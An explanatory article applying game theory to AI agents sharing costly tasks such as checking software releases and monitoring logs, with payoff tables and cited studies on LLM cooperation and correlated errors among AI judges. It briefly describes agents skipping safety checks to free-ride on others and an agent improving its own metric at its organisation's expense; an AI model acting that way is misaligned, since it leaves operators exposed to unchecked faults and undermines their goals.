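# Cooperation among AI agents on shared, costly tasks: how the payoff structure matters

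## Shared work as a game

AI agents are software systems, most now built on large language models, that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. As more people and companies deploy them, agents come to depend on the same software, data and infrastructure, which someone has to maintain. Whoever does that work bears the cost, while everyone benefits. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out when such tasks get done and when each party leaves them to the others.

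Suppose two agents, A and B, work for different operators and rely on the same open-source software package. Any new release may contain a fault or malicious code, so one of the agents should test it before either installs it. Testing uses computing time and delays the tester's own work. The tester publishes its findings, so the other agent gets the same benefit without running the test.

Human developers already argue over a similar case. In September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of a group of packages with more than 2 billion combined weekly downloads. The versions stayed online for about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing software updates, now waits at least three days after a release before proposing it, except for security fixes. InfoQ (2026) reported the change in July. The delay protects a project only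 if somebody else examines the release in the meantime. Cal Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objected that those who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers. William Woodruff, who had argued for such delays, replied that security companies do the examining and have a financial incentive to find malware fast, as Joe Brockmeier (2026) recounts in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*. The two men disagree, in effect, about who gains what from doing the check. Woodruff's answer does not help agents A and B, because their operators, unlike a firm that sells detection, earn nothing from checking.

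### The payoff table

A payoff structure specifies each agent's gain or loss for every combination of choices. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, defined one for computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's effort. Agent i's expected payoff is P(F(x₁, x₂))·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ, which is the expected value it gets from the system minus the cost of its own effort. The two agents' efforts are x₁ and x₂, F describes how they combine, P is the resulting probability that the system works, vᵢ is what a working system is worth to agent i, and cᵢ is agent i's cost per unit of effort.

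The payoffs for A and B in this example are invented. One check benefits each agent by 5 points. A second, independent check catches a few faults the first one missed, raising the benefit to 6 points each. An agent that runs a check loses 3 points. If neither agent runs a check, both get 0.

| | B checks | B does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 2, B gets 5 |
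| **A does not check** | A gets 5, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

In this setting, an agent cooperates by running the check and defects by leaving it to the other agent. Game theorists label the four possible payoffs with letters. T (temptation) is what an agent gets when it alone defects, here 5. R (reward) is what each gets when both cooperate, here 3. S (the "sucker's payoff") is what an agent gets when it alone cooperates, here 2. P (punishment) is what each gets when both defect, here 0. Because T > R > S > P, this is a Snowdrift game. If the check took 5.5 points to run, the same reasoning would produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other agent does.

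An agent's best response is the choice that earns it the most points, given what the other does. If B checks, A's best response is to stay idle, for 5 points instead of 3. If B stays idle, A's best response is to check, for 2 points instead of 0. The same holds for B with the roles reversed. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. The table has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which both agents choose with certainty. In one, A checks and B stays idle, and in the other, B checks and A stays idle. In each, the agent that checks gets 2 points and the idle agent gets 5.

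The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose B checks with probability p. A then averages 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p points if it checks and 5p if it stays idle. These are equal when p is one half, and the same holds for B. If each agent independently checks half the time, neither can do better by changing its probability. Each averages 2.5 points, and a quarter of releases go out unchecked.

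That last result shows why researchers call such situations social dilemmas, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes as cases where selfish incentives diverge from the collective good. At the mixed equilibrium, A earns an average of 2.5 points whether it checks or not. Its check raises B's average from 1 point to 4, but A has no selfish reason to count those 3 points. Both agents would do better if both always checked, since each would earn 3, but either could then get 5 by stopping. The total is largest, at 7 points, when exactly one agent checks, but that agent gets 2 and the other gets 5, so each would rather be the one that doesn't check.

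So far the agents have met once. Software packages have many releases, so A and B are more likely to play an iterated game, in which the same agents face the same table repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. Models of such games usually include a continuation probability, the chance after each round that another follows. If that chance is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average; at 0.99 it lasts a hundred (the average is 1 divided by the chance of stopping). Each agent then has to consider later rounds, because saving itself 3 points today may make its partner less helpful at the next release. Experimenters can tell the agents one continuation rule and use another to end the game. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, told language models that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round, but recorded exactly 200 rounds without announcing the end.

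### What counts as a payoff for an AI agent

In experiments with people, participants are usually paid for the points they earn. With an AI agent, it is less obvious what the numbers in the payoff table stand for. They can be points described in a prompt, rewards used to train the model, or resources and goals set by an operator. The same agent's best choice can differ depending on which of these the numbers represent.

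Payoffs are easiest to study when they are points in a prompt, because the experimenter can write the rules into the text and ask the model for a choice. Liu and colleagues did this with 21 versions of openly released models from seven families. A high score in such a game has no consequences for the model, so researchers have to measure how much the points influence its choices. One test used a public goods game, in which the players' contributions are multiplied and shared equally, including with those who gave nothing. The prompt told the model that the current round was the last, and keeping the contribution earned more points whatever the others did. The models still contributed 73.7 per cent of the time on average. They may have absorbed a habit of fairness or failed to work out the incentive, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which. Either way, it would be a mistake to assume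 that a language model maximises whatever points its prompt mentions.

Reward during training is a score that a learning algorithm uses to adjust a model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. It shapes the tendencies the model has once deployed, but a deployed agent does not receive it when deciding whether to run a check. The developers of the language models in *Coopshift* had trained them for things such as following instructions and giving preferred answers, without using the game's points. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, by contrast, several agents learn by trial and error inside the game, so the payoff table can supply the reward. Hammond and colleagues cite work in which designers added a penalty for unequal outcomes to the agents' rewards, and cooperation in repeated social dilemmas improved.

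Operators supply the remaining kind of payoff through computing budgets, deadlines and performance targets. In the running example, the 3-point cost falls on the operator, which pays for the computing time and waits longer for its results. That cost influences the agent only through instructions, spending limits or the measure the operator uses to judge it. An agent that must finish as many tasks per hour as possible has a reason to skip the check even if its operator would, on reflection, want the check done. Agents with the same owner therefore don't necessarily have the same interests. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes this tension inside single organisations, where an agent can improve its own metric at the expense of the organisation's goals.

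All three can be present at once. A's prompt might assign 5 points to a safe release, its training might have favoured quick answers, and its operator might cap its computing budget below what a check requires. An experiment that changes only the points in the prompt doesn't show what the agent would do if its training and budget changed.

### Agents with one common objective

Suppose a single operator runs both agents and gives each the same goal, to maximise the total in the table. The total is 7 if exactly one agent checks, 6 if both do and 0 if neither does. Neither agent then has a reason to leave the check to the other, because the 3 points come out of the total whichever agent runs it. They still have to settle which one will run it, and if they guess wrongly, they either lose a point to a second check or let the release through untested.

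Hammond and colleagues call this kind of failure "miscoordination" and reserve "conflict" for failures among agents with different goals. They stress that this distinction requires the agents to have identical preferences over outcomes, not just symmetric ones. The original table is symmetric because A and B face the same numbers, but A prefers the outcome in which B works, and B prefers the one in which A works.

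With a common objective, one agent can announce that it will run the check and the other can leave it alone, since neither has a reason to lie or deviate. With separate payoffs, an agent does better to announce that it won't run the check, if it can commit to that first. When A commits to staying idle, B's best response is to check, and A gets 5 points to B's 2. Varian found the same advantage in a related model, where reliability depends on the sum of two agents' efforts. The agent that moves first picks the outcome it prefers, and the system is no more reliable than it would be with simultaneous moves, and sometimes less.

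Agents that want the same thing can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers built the clash into the training, the result shows that such failures can happen but is little evidence of how common they are. The researchers expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. They are less hopeful about conflict, where greater capability may make the outcome worse because the agents have different aims.

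### Cooperation rate and completion rate

Experiments on social dilemmas usually report a cooperation rate, the share of individual choices that are cooperative. An operator that depends on the software package cares more about the completion rate, the share of rounds in which the shared task gets done. In the running example, that is the share of releases that at least one agent checks.

The same cooperation rate can lead to quite different outcomes. If A and B each check half of all releases, the cooperation rate is 50 per cent, but the number of releases that get checked depends on how much their checks overlap.

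| Pattern of checks | Cooperation rate | Completion rate | Average points per agent per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents take turns | 50% | 100% | 3.5 |
| Each agent tosses its own coin | 50% | 75% | 2.5 |
| Both check the same half of the releases | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |

More cooperation can leave both agents worse off. If both checked every release, the cooperation rate would double to 100 per cent, but each would earn 3 points instead of the 3.5 they earn by taking turns, because the second check adds less than it costs. The patterns rank differently when a task needs both agents at once, because turn-taking would never complete it, while working in the same half of the rounds would complete it half the time.

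A published cooperation rate therefore doesn't show on its own how well a group did. Liu and colleagues also had groups of three play a Volunteer's Dilemma, in which one volunteer secures the benefit for everyone and any further volunteer bears the cost without adding to the benefit. When volunteering cost 87.5 per cent of the benefit and models could see up to forty past rounds, those at the last training stage in the comparison volunteered 33.8 per cent of the time. At that rate, a group whose members always volunteered in the same rounds would get the benefit in about a third of rounds, while a group whose members took turns would get it in every round. Liu and colleagues treat the rate in this game as a measure of willingness to supply the benefit, and add that a group's performance depends on supplying it without more than one member bearing the cost.

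## The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game

Agents A and B both benefit from a check of their shared package, whichever of them runs it. Suppose instead that they rely on different packages, and each can test only the package the other uses. A check is just as useful, but the agent that does the work gets none of the benefit. The standard Prisoner's Dilemma differs from the Snowdrift game in who receives the benefit. In *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, a review for biologists, Doebeli and Hauert (2005) define both games by the benefit b of cooperating and its cost c, where b > c > 0.

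### The two payoff tables

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates pays c and gives the other agent b. An agent that defects pays nothing and gives nothing. These are the payoffs to the agent choosing the row:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = b − c | S = −c |
| **Defect** | T = b | P = 0 |

An agent gets c more points by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. If B cooperates, A gets b by defecting and b − c by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −c by cooperating. The only equilibrium is for both to defect and get 0, although each would get b − c if both cooperated. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) illustrates this with two men who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. Donating leaves the donor worse off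 and helps only the recipient.

In the Snowdrift game, a snowdrift blocks the road between two drivers. Getting home is worth b to each driver, and clearing the snow has a total cost of c. One driver can do all the shovelling, or they can share it at a cost of c/2 each.

| Snowdrift game | The other works | The other stays idle |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | R = b − c/2 | S = b − c |
| **Stay idle** | T = b | P = 0 |

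If the other driver is shovelling, staying in the car saves c/2. If the other driver stays put, shovelling alone yields b − c, which is better than spending the night in the snow. Each driver's best response is therefore to do the opposite of what the other does. Two AI agents would be in the same position if they could split a package's files and each test half.

### How often the work gets done

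When nothing settles which driver will shovel, the mixed equilibrium is the natural prediction, because it treats the two alike. If the other agent works with probability p, an agent's average payoffs are:

- from working: p(b − c/2) + (1 − p)(b − c) = b − c + pc/2
- from staying idle: pb

Setting these equal, as with the original table, gives b − c = p(b − c/2), and therefore

p = (b − c) / (b − c/2) = 1 − c/(2b − c).

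If the other agent works more often than this, staying idle pays better, and if it works less often, working does.

Doebeli and Hauert derive the same expression differently, using a model of a large population whose members meet at random. Each member either always works or always stays idle, and the type that earns more becomes more common. Workers earn more than idlers when workers are rare and less when they are common, so the share of workers settles at 1 − c/(2b − c). Under the same process in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators die out.

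With b = 300 and c = 200, the payoffs are T = 300, R = 200, S = 100 and P = 0. *Human cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kümmerli et al., 2007) used these values in an experiment with people. The formula gives p = 1 − 200/400, or one half. Both agents stay idle in a quarter of rounds, so the completion rate is 75 per cent. The four outcomes are equally likely, so an agent's average payoff is (300 + 200 + 100 + 0)/4 = 150, compared with 200 if both always worked.

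Keeping b at 300 and changing the cost shows how much the prediction depends on it:

| Cost c | Chance that each agent works | Rounds in which nobody works | Average payoff at equilibrium | Average payoff if both always work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 0.3% | 284 | 285 |
| 150 | 67% | 11% | 200 | 225 |
| 200 | 50% | 25% | 150 | 200 |
| 270 | 18% | 67% | 55 | 165 |
| 299 | 0.7% | 99% | 2 | 150.5 |

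In the Snowdrift game, there is hardly a dilemma when the task takes little effort. If it takes a lot, the equilibrium is almost as bad as everyone defecting, even though an agent that did the work alone would still gain overall.

These figures assume that two workers can split the cost. Drivers can see each other, but two agents that each start a full test, unaware of the other, will both bear the full cost of 200. Working then brings in 100 whatever the other agent does, staying idle brings in 300p, and the two are equal when p is one third. Nobody works in 44 per cent of rounds, and the average payoff drops from 150 to 100. Each agent is less willing to work because a partner can no longer take on half the cost.

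### When a higher cost changes the game

If c rises above b, a driver who clears the road alone ends up with a net loss. With b = 300 and c = 400, the payoffs become T = 300, R = 100, P = 0 and S = −100. The game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma, with T > R > P > S, and each driver does better by staying in the car whatever the other does. Both would still gain from sharing the work, since each would put in 200 for a benefit of 300. As Doebeli and Hauert point out, this remains true until c reaches 2b. Beyond that, the work outweighs the drivers' combined benefit.

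The task hasn't changed, and both drivers still benefit from it. A safety check that helps everyone who uses a package is therefore a Snowdrift game only if an agent that does all the work alone is still better off than with no check.

However, predicted behaviour changes gradually as c passes b. At a cost of 299, each agent already works less than 1 per cent of the time in equilibrium, and at 301 it never works. The likelihood that a task gets done therefore depends on how far b exceeds c, and when c is just below b, it is little higher in a Snowdrift game than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The two games still differ in what would help: choosing which agent does the work is enough at 299, because that agent has no reason to refuse, but not at 301, where it does.

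### Comparing what work adds with what it costs

Few real tasks match either of these tables exactly, but two comparisons are enough to classify most of them. The first is whether A gets a higher payoff by working than by idling when B is idle, which is true if S is greater than P. The second is whether A gets a higher payoff by working than by idling when B is working, which is true if R is greater than T.

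| Does work pay for itself when the other is idle? | Does it when the other is working? | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Snowdrift |
| No | No | Prisoner's Dilemma, provided both prefer joint work to no work |
| No | Yes | Assurance game |
| Yes | Yes | No dilemma, since both will work |

*A single 'weight-lifting' game covers all kinds of games* (Yamamoto, Ito and colleagues, 2019) sets out this test with two people carrying a heavy load. Each can lift, at a cost of c, or pretend to. The chance of success rises with the number who really lift, and both share in the reward for success and the fine for failure. If b is the difference in payoff between success and failure, each lifter's effort is worth b times the amount it adds to the chance of success. When the two efforts together are worth less than c to each person, neither effort covers its cost, so both people defect, and they would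 be worse off if both lifted. Yamamoto and colleagues call this case "trivial defection".

A security check fits this description well, because it reduces the odds of an incident without ruling one out. Suppose, for illustration, that a release is safe 90 per cent of the time with no check, 98 per cent with one and 99 per cent with two, and that avoiding an incident is worth 100 points to each agent. The first check then adds 8 points for each agent and the second adds 1. If an agent gives up less than 1 point to run a check, both agents will run one. Between 1 and 8 points they are in a Snowdrift game, between 8 and 9 in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and above 9 in trivial defection. The Snowdrift range is wide here because the first check adds much more than the second.

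How much the second agent's work adds to the benefit matters even when the total benefit stays the same. In the next table, two checks always give each agent 6 points, and each agent that checks loses a fixed 4 points. Only the split of the 6 points between the first and second check varies.

| Returns | First check adds | Second check adds | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
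| Diminishing | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Snowdrift |
| Constant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Increasing | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −3 | Assurance |

With constant returns, working is either worth the cost whatever the other agent does or never worth it. At a cost of 2 points, the middle row would not be a dilemma. Diminishing returns produce a Snowdrift game only when the cost falls between what the first worker adds and what the second adds. If the checks added 3.5 and 2.5 points, neither would cover its cost of 4, and the game would again be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

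*Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas* (Hauert, Michor and colleagues, 2006) describes all these cases with one number, w. Each additional worker adds w times as much as the one before, so returns diminish when w is below 1 and increase when it is above 1. The paper's example of diminishing returns is yeast, whose cells release an enzyme that turns their surroundings into food. The first food may keep a cell alive, but additional food is worth less and less until the cell is full. Returns can increase when doubling the enzyme more than doubles the reaction's speed.

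In an Assurance game, agents may fail to cooperate because each doubts that the other will. Iyer and Killingback describe two rowers who will reach their destination if either of them rows, but will get there in time for a party only if both do. Arriving is worth b/2, the party is worth a further 3b/2, and rowing costs between b/2 and 3b/2. Each rower therefore does better by rowing if the other rows, and by not rowing otherwise. If rowing costs b, each should row when the other is more than 50% likely to row. A rule that blocks a software release only when two agents independently report a fault would have the same structure, because one report would not block the release.

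### When both should work and when one should

How many agents should do a task in a Snowdrift game depends on whether the total payoff is larger when both work, 2R, or when only one does, T + S. In *Dilemmas of Partial Cooperation*, Stark (2010) centres his analysis on this comparison and complains that much of the literature leaves out games in which T + S is larger.

In the version with a shared cost, the drivers' total payoff is the same whether one or both of them shovel. If both shovel, the total is 2(b − c/2), and if one does, it is b + (b − c). Both equal 2b − c, because either way the road is cleared at a total cost of c. The advantage of shoveling together is that both drivers get the same payoff in every round and don't have to decide whose turn it is.

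When each worker pays a fixed cost, the totals usually differ. A second worker costs the pair c and adds its benefit twice, once for each agent. It is worth having if the benefit to each agent is more than half of c. In a Snowdrift game that benefit is always less than c, or the second agent would work without any persuasion. In the invented security example, where the first check adds 8 points for each agent and the second adds 1, the dividing line is a cost of 2 points:

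| Cost of a check | Total if both check (2R) | Total if one checks (T + S) | Best for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 14.5 | Both check |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | Either |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | One checks |

*Classifying games like the Prisoner's Dilemma* calls Snowdrift the "Farmer's Dilemma" and counts it as two games, depending on whether both players ought to work or only one. When both should work, they need a way to hold each other to it. When only one should, they have to choose which, and a symmetric game gives them no basis for choosing. A cooperation rate of 50 per cent can be ideal when only one should work, but never when both should.

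If agents can't arrange who works, they may have to decide independently, each working with the same probability. Stark derives the probability that maximises the pair's total. For the original table, with T = 5, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 0, his formula gives seven eighths. Each agent would then average about 3.06 points, and at least one of them would check about 98 per cent of releases. The average was 2.5 at the equilibrium and 3.5 when the agents took turns. A little over half of this one-point gap is therefore due to each agent ignoring the other's benefit, and the rest to their not knowing who will act.

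Comparing 2R with T + S also matters outside the Snowdrift game. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, 2R is twice T + S, so both should cooperate. But when a check in the original example costs 5.5 points, 2R is 1 and T + S is 4.5. The pair then does best if exactly one agent checks, but neither has a selfish reason to do it. Even trivial defection can involve this kind of loss. In the security example, a check that costs 10 points isn't worth running for either agent alone, and two checks would leave both worse off than none. A single check would still bring the pair 16 points at a cost of 10. Stark notes that an older classification rated such games "almost trivial" because it covered only single encounters, in which one agent would have to bear the loss with no chance to recover it.

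### Two models of cooperation

For decades the Prisoner's Dilemma was the standard model of cooperation in biology. Doebeli and Hauert argue that the Snowdrift game should be used alongside it as a separate model, because it raises a different problem. Researchers using the Prisoner's Dilemma have to explain how cooperation can exist at all. In the Snowdrift game, some cooperation persists without any supporting mechanism, so the question is what makes it more or less common. A mechanism that promotes cooperation in one game may reduce it in the other.

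The main evidence comes from simulations in which individuals occupy the squares of a grid and play only against their neighbours. After each round, an individual may adopt a neighbour's behaviour, depending on which of the two earned more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this arrangement keeps cooperators from dying out. They form compact clusters in which they mostly meet one another, and defectors can exploit only those at the edge. In the Snowdrift game, individuals earn more by doing the opposite of their neighbours, so cooperators end up in thin, branching lines with defectors on every side. Unless the cost of cooperating is low, fewer cooperators survive than when everyone meets at random, and at high costs they disappear.

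The games also have different outcomes when individuals can choose how much effort to make. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an individual's effort lowers its own payoff and raises only its partner's, so effort declines to zero over the generations. In the Snowdrift game, the benefit depends on the combined effort of both. Depending on how benefits and costs rise with effort, the population may settle on a moderate level or split into individuals that contribute a lot and others that contribute almost nothing. Doebeli and Hauert call this split the "Tragedy of the Commune" and suggest that among humans it could cause conflict over fairness.

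These results apply to behaviour that spreads by reproduction or imitation, and two agents reasoning about a single decision may not act like a population on a grid. But the result for clusters follows from the payoffs, and it is a reason to be cautious about agents that copy one another. Copying a hard-working neighbour helps in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a Snowdrift game where one worker is enough, it duplicates work, and copying an idle neighbour leaves the task undone.

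A year after the review, Doebeli, Hauert and two other researchers put both games into the single framework based on w. The games can still be treated as distinct, because the best response to an idle partner changes at a definite point even when costs and returns vary smoothly.

Hauert and colleagues also claim that the Snowdrift game may apply widely in nature. It fits cases where cooperators benefit from what they produce, but others can exploit it. Meerkats take turns standing guard, and if no other meerkat in the group is on watch, a meerkat may do best for itself by keeping watch. Yeast cells that produce a food-releasing enzyme may avoid starvation, although their neighbours eat too. Greig and Travisano studied the yeast experimentally and interpreted it as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Hauert and colleagues think Snowdrift is the better description, because the experiment found that cheating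 was advantageous only when a substantial part of the population was producing the enzyme. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, cheating would have been advantageous at any proportion.

The evidence is weaker for sticklebacks, which approach a predator in pairs to inspect it. Biologists long took this for a Prisoner's Dilemma, but according to Hauert and colleagues, experiments have confirmed only that T > R > S. Nobody has established whether P is higher or lower than S, that is, whether a fish does better by leaving the predator uninspected or by inspecting it alone. This comparison separates the two games. Interactions between viruses that infect the same bacterium did have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma when researchers measured them, and later evolved into a Snowdrift game.

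The argument for Snowdrift only partly applies to shared software. An agent that checks a package it uses itself receives some of the benefit, which rules out the pure form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where all the benefit goes to the partner. Whether that share is enough to justify checking alone depends on the operator. One that runs a payment system may find the check worthwhile even if nobody else helps, while one that uses the same package in a hobby project may never find it worthwhile.

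## Safety checks and monitoring shared by several agents

The value of a second safety check depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose agents A and B use the same package, and a new release contains a fault. Catching the fault before installation is worth 100 points to each agent, and each agent's check catches it with probability 0.8. If the checks are independent, both miss the fault with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so together they catch it 96 per cent of the time. The first check then adds 80 points to each agent's average payoff, and the second adds 16.

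If an agent that checks pays a cost c, then T = 80, R = 96 − c, S = 80 − c and P = 0. The game changes as the cost rises:

| Cost of a check | T | R | S | P | Total if both check | Total if one checks | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 86 | 70 | 0 | 172 | 150 | No dilemma |
| 18 | 80 | 78 | 62 | 0 | 156 | 142 | Snowdrift, both should check |
| 50 | 80 | 46 | 30 | 0 | 92 | 110 | Snowdrift, one should check |
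| 90 | 80 | 6 | −10 | 0 | 12 | 70 | Prisoner's Dilemma |

If running a check takes 10 points from an agent, each agent runs one regardless of what the other does, because even a second check brings it 16 points. At 18 points, an agent running the second check loses 2 points overall, but the other agent gains 16, so the pair is worse off if either stops. At 50, a second check takes more than the 32 points it brings the pair. At 90, neither agent will check alone, and the payoffs are ranked as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The pair would still do much better with one check, which brings them 160 points and takes 90, than with two.

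If nothing settles who checks, each agent in the mixed equilibrium checks with probability p = (80 − c)/64. This makes the average payoff from checking, 80 + 16p − c, equal to the average payoff from staying idle, 80p. At a cost of 18, p is 97 per cent and the agents catch the fault 95 per cent of the time, almost as often as if both always checked. At a cost of 50, p is 47 per cent, and the completion rate is 72 per cent if the task is to run at least one check but only 61 per cent if the task is to find the fault.

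These payoffs assume that the release is certain to contain a fault. If only one release in ten contains a fault, and the agents can't tell which, the first check is worth an average of 8 points to each agent and the second 1.6. Both agents were willing to run a check that costs 10 points when the fault was certain, but now neither will, which makes this a case of trivial defection. The rarer the fault, the less a check must cost for any agent to have a reason of its own to run it.

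### When both agents miss the same faults

Suppose A and B use similar models that tend to miss the same faults. Each check still catches the fault 80 per cent of the time, but a second check raises the chance of catching it only to 84 per cent, so it adds 4 points instead of 16. At a cost of 10 per check, the payoffs become T = 80, R = 74, S = 70 and P = 0. This makes the game a Snowdrift game, and the pair does slightly better with one check (150 points) than with two (148).

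At the mixed equilibrium each agent checks 92 per cent of the time, and together they catch the fault 83 per cent of the time, down from 96 per cent when the checks were independent. Nearly all of that drop comes directly from the shared blind spots, because the agents would catch the fault only 84 per cent of the time even if both always checked. The change in incentives lowers the rate by about one more percentage point.

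This example can be compared with measurements by using the correlation coefficient ρ between the two agents' misses, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Both agents miss the fault with probability 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so the second check adds 16(1 − ρ) points. An addition of 4 points corresponds to ρ = 0.75. The check that costs 10 points becomes a Snowdrift game once ρ exceeds 0.375.

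Some of the most capable current models are above that line, at least when they judge text. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one dataset. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By a standard statistical measure, their three votes contained about as much information as 1.4 independent votes. Among ten judges built from smaller, openly released models, the average correlation was 0.21.

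If those correlations held in the example, the second check would add about 7 points with the more capable models and 12.6 with the smaller ones. At a cost of 10, agents using the more capable models would be in a Snowdrift game where both should check, while agents using the smaller ones would have no dilemma. But choosing the better of two responses is a different task from finding a fault in software, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

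Using another company's model for the second check may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors if they shared a developer or base architecture, but also if they were individually accurate. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and a separate type of AI judge.

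Pairing a strong model with a weak one makes their errors more independent, but the weak model also makes more errors. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of smaller models. Adding five small models to six frontier ones roughly doubled the independent information, but the majority vote of all eleven was 91.5 per cent accurate, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three frontier judges from different companies.

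Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found a similar result in a test closer to fault-finding. The test used 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another developer found 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by the strongest outside model were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from combining different models. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original one. The study is a single-author preprint, and Song excluded one set of reviews because its origin was uncertain.

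### Dividing the work

Agents can also split a task so that neither repeats the other's work. Suppose A and B monitor a log of network activity for signs of an attack that would cost each of them 100 points. Reading the whole log costs 50 points and catches the attack 80 per cent of the time, so if an agent that checks the log has to read all of it, the two are in the Snowdrift game from the earlier table. Reading half the log costs 25 points. The result of splitting the log depends on how much reading one half is worth when nobody reads the other.

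If the signs are equally likely to appear in either half of the log, each half that an agent reads adds 40 points to both agents' payoffs, whether or not anyone reads the other half. Returns are therefore constant. Reading a half subtracts 25 points from the reader's payoff, less than the 40 it adds, so both agents will read a half and get 55 points each. If one agent read the whole log instead, the total would still be 110, but the reader would get 30 points and the idle agent 80.

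If an attacker can see which half nobody reads and confine the attack to it, reading only one half adds 0 points. Reading the second half as well adds 80, which makes this an Assurance game.

| Arrangement | Cost to each agent that works | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reads the whole log | 50 | 80 | 46 | 30 | 0 | Snowdrift |
| Each reads half, and each half protects separately | 25 | 40 | 55 | 15 | 0 | No dilemma |
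| Each reads half, and one unread half defeats the purpose | 25 | 0 | 55 | −25 | 0 | Assurance |

In the Assurance game, an idle agent gains nothing from the other's effort, but an agent expects to gain by reading only if the chance that the other reads too is above 25/80, or about 31 per cent. If reading half the log subtracted 60 points from an agent's payoff, the threshold would be 75 per cent. An agent also gains nothing by breaking a promise to read, so such promises are more believable than in a Snowdrift game.

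When each half protects separately, the agents avoid a dilemma only if two conditions hold. First, reading half the log must cost less than the 40 points it brings the reader. If it costs between 40 and 80 points, the agents are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Because returns are constant, no Snowdrift range separates that case from the one without a dilemma. Second, neither agent can be able to read the other's half. If B has access to the whole log, A can refuse its share and expect to get 80 points from B's reading, because B gets 30 points from reading both halves and only 15 from reading one.

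When two agents divide a log, each part is read only once, and they catch 80 per cent of attacks instead of the 96 per cent that two independent readings of the whole log would catch. Dividing the log gives the same total payoff as having one agent read all of it, so either arrangement is better than two full readings when a full reading costs more than the 32 points that a second one would bring the pair. Shared blind spots lower that threshold. If the second reading adds only 4 points to each agent, dividing is better at any cost above 8 points.

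### The Volunteer's Dilemma

A popular package has far more than two users, any of whom could check it. Andreas Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) analyses the case where one volunteer is enough to secure a benefit for everyone. Each of n agents receives b if at least one of them acts, and every agent that acts bears the full cost c, which is smaller than b.

An agent that acts gets b − c for certain. An agent that abstains gets b unless all the others abstain too. If each of the others abstains with probability q, all n − 1 of them abstain with probability qⁿ⁻¹, so an abstaining agent averages b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). At the mixed equilibrium the two payoffs are equal:

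b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), which gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b.

Each agent therefore abstains with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). Nobody acts with probability qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). When acting costs a fifth of the benefit, so that c/b is 0.2, the results are:

| Number of agents | Each agent acts | Nobody acts | More than one acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 51% |
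| Very many | close to 0% | 20% | 48% |

Adding agents makes each one much less willing to do the task and lowers the chance that it gets done by a smaller amount. As the number of agents rises from two to ten, the cooperation rate falls from 80 to 16 per cent and the completion rate from 96 to 83 per cent. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Kwak, Lees and colleagues, 2020) connects this pattern with the bystander effect, people's tendency to help less when others are present. Laboratory tests with people generally support the fall in individual willingness. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) reports that they typically don't support the fall in completion.

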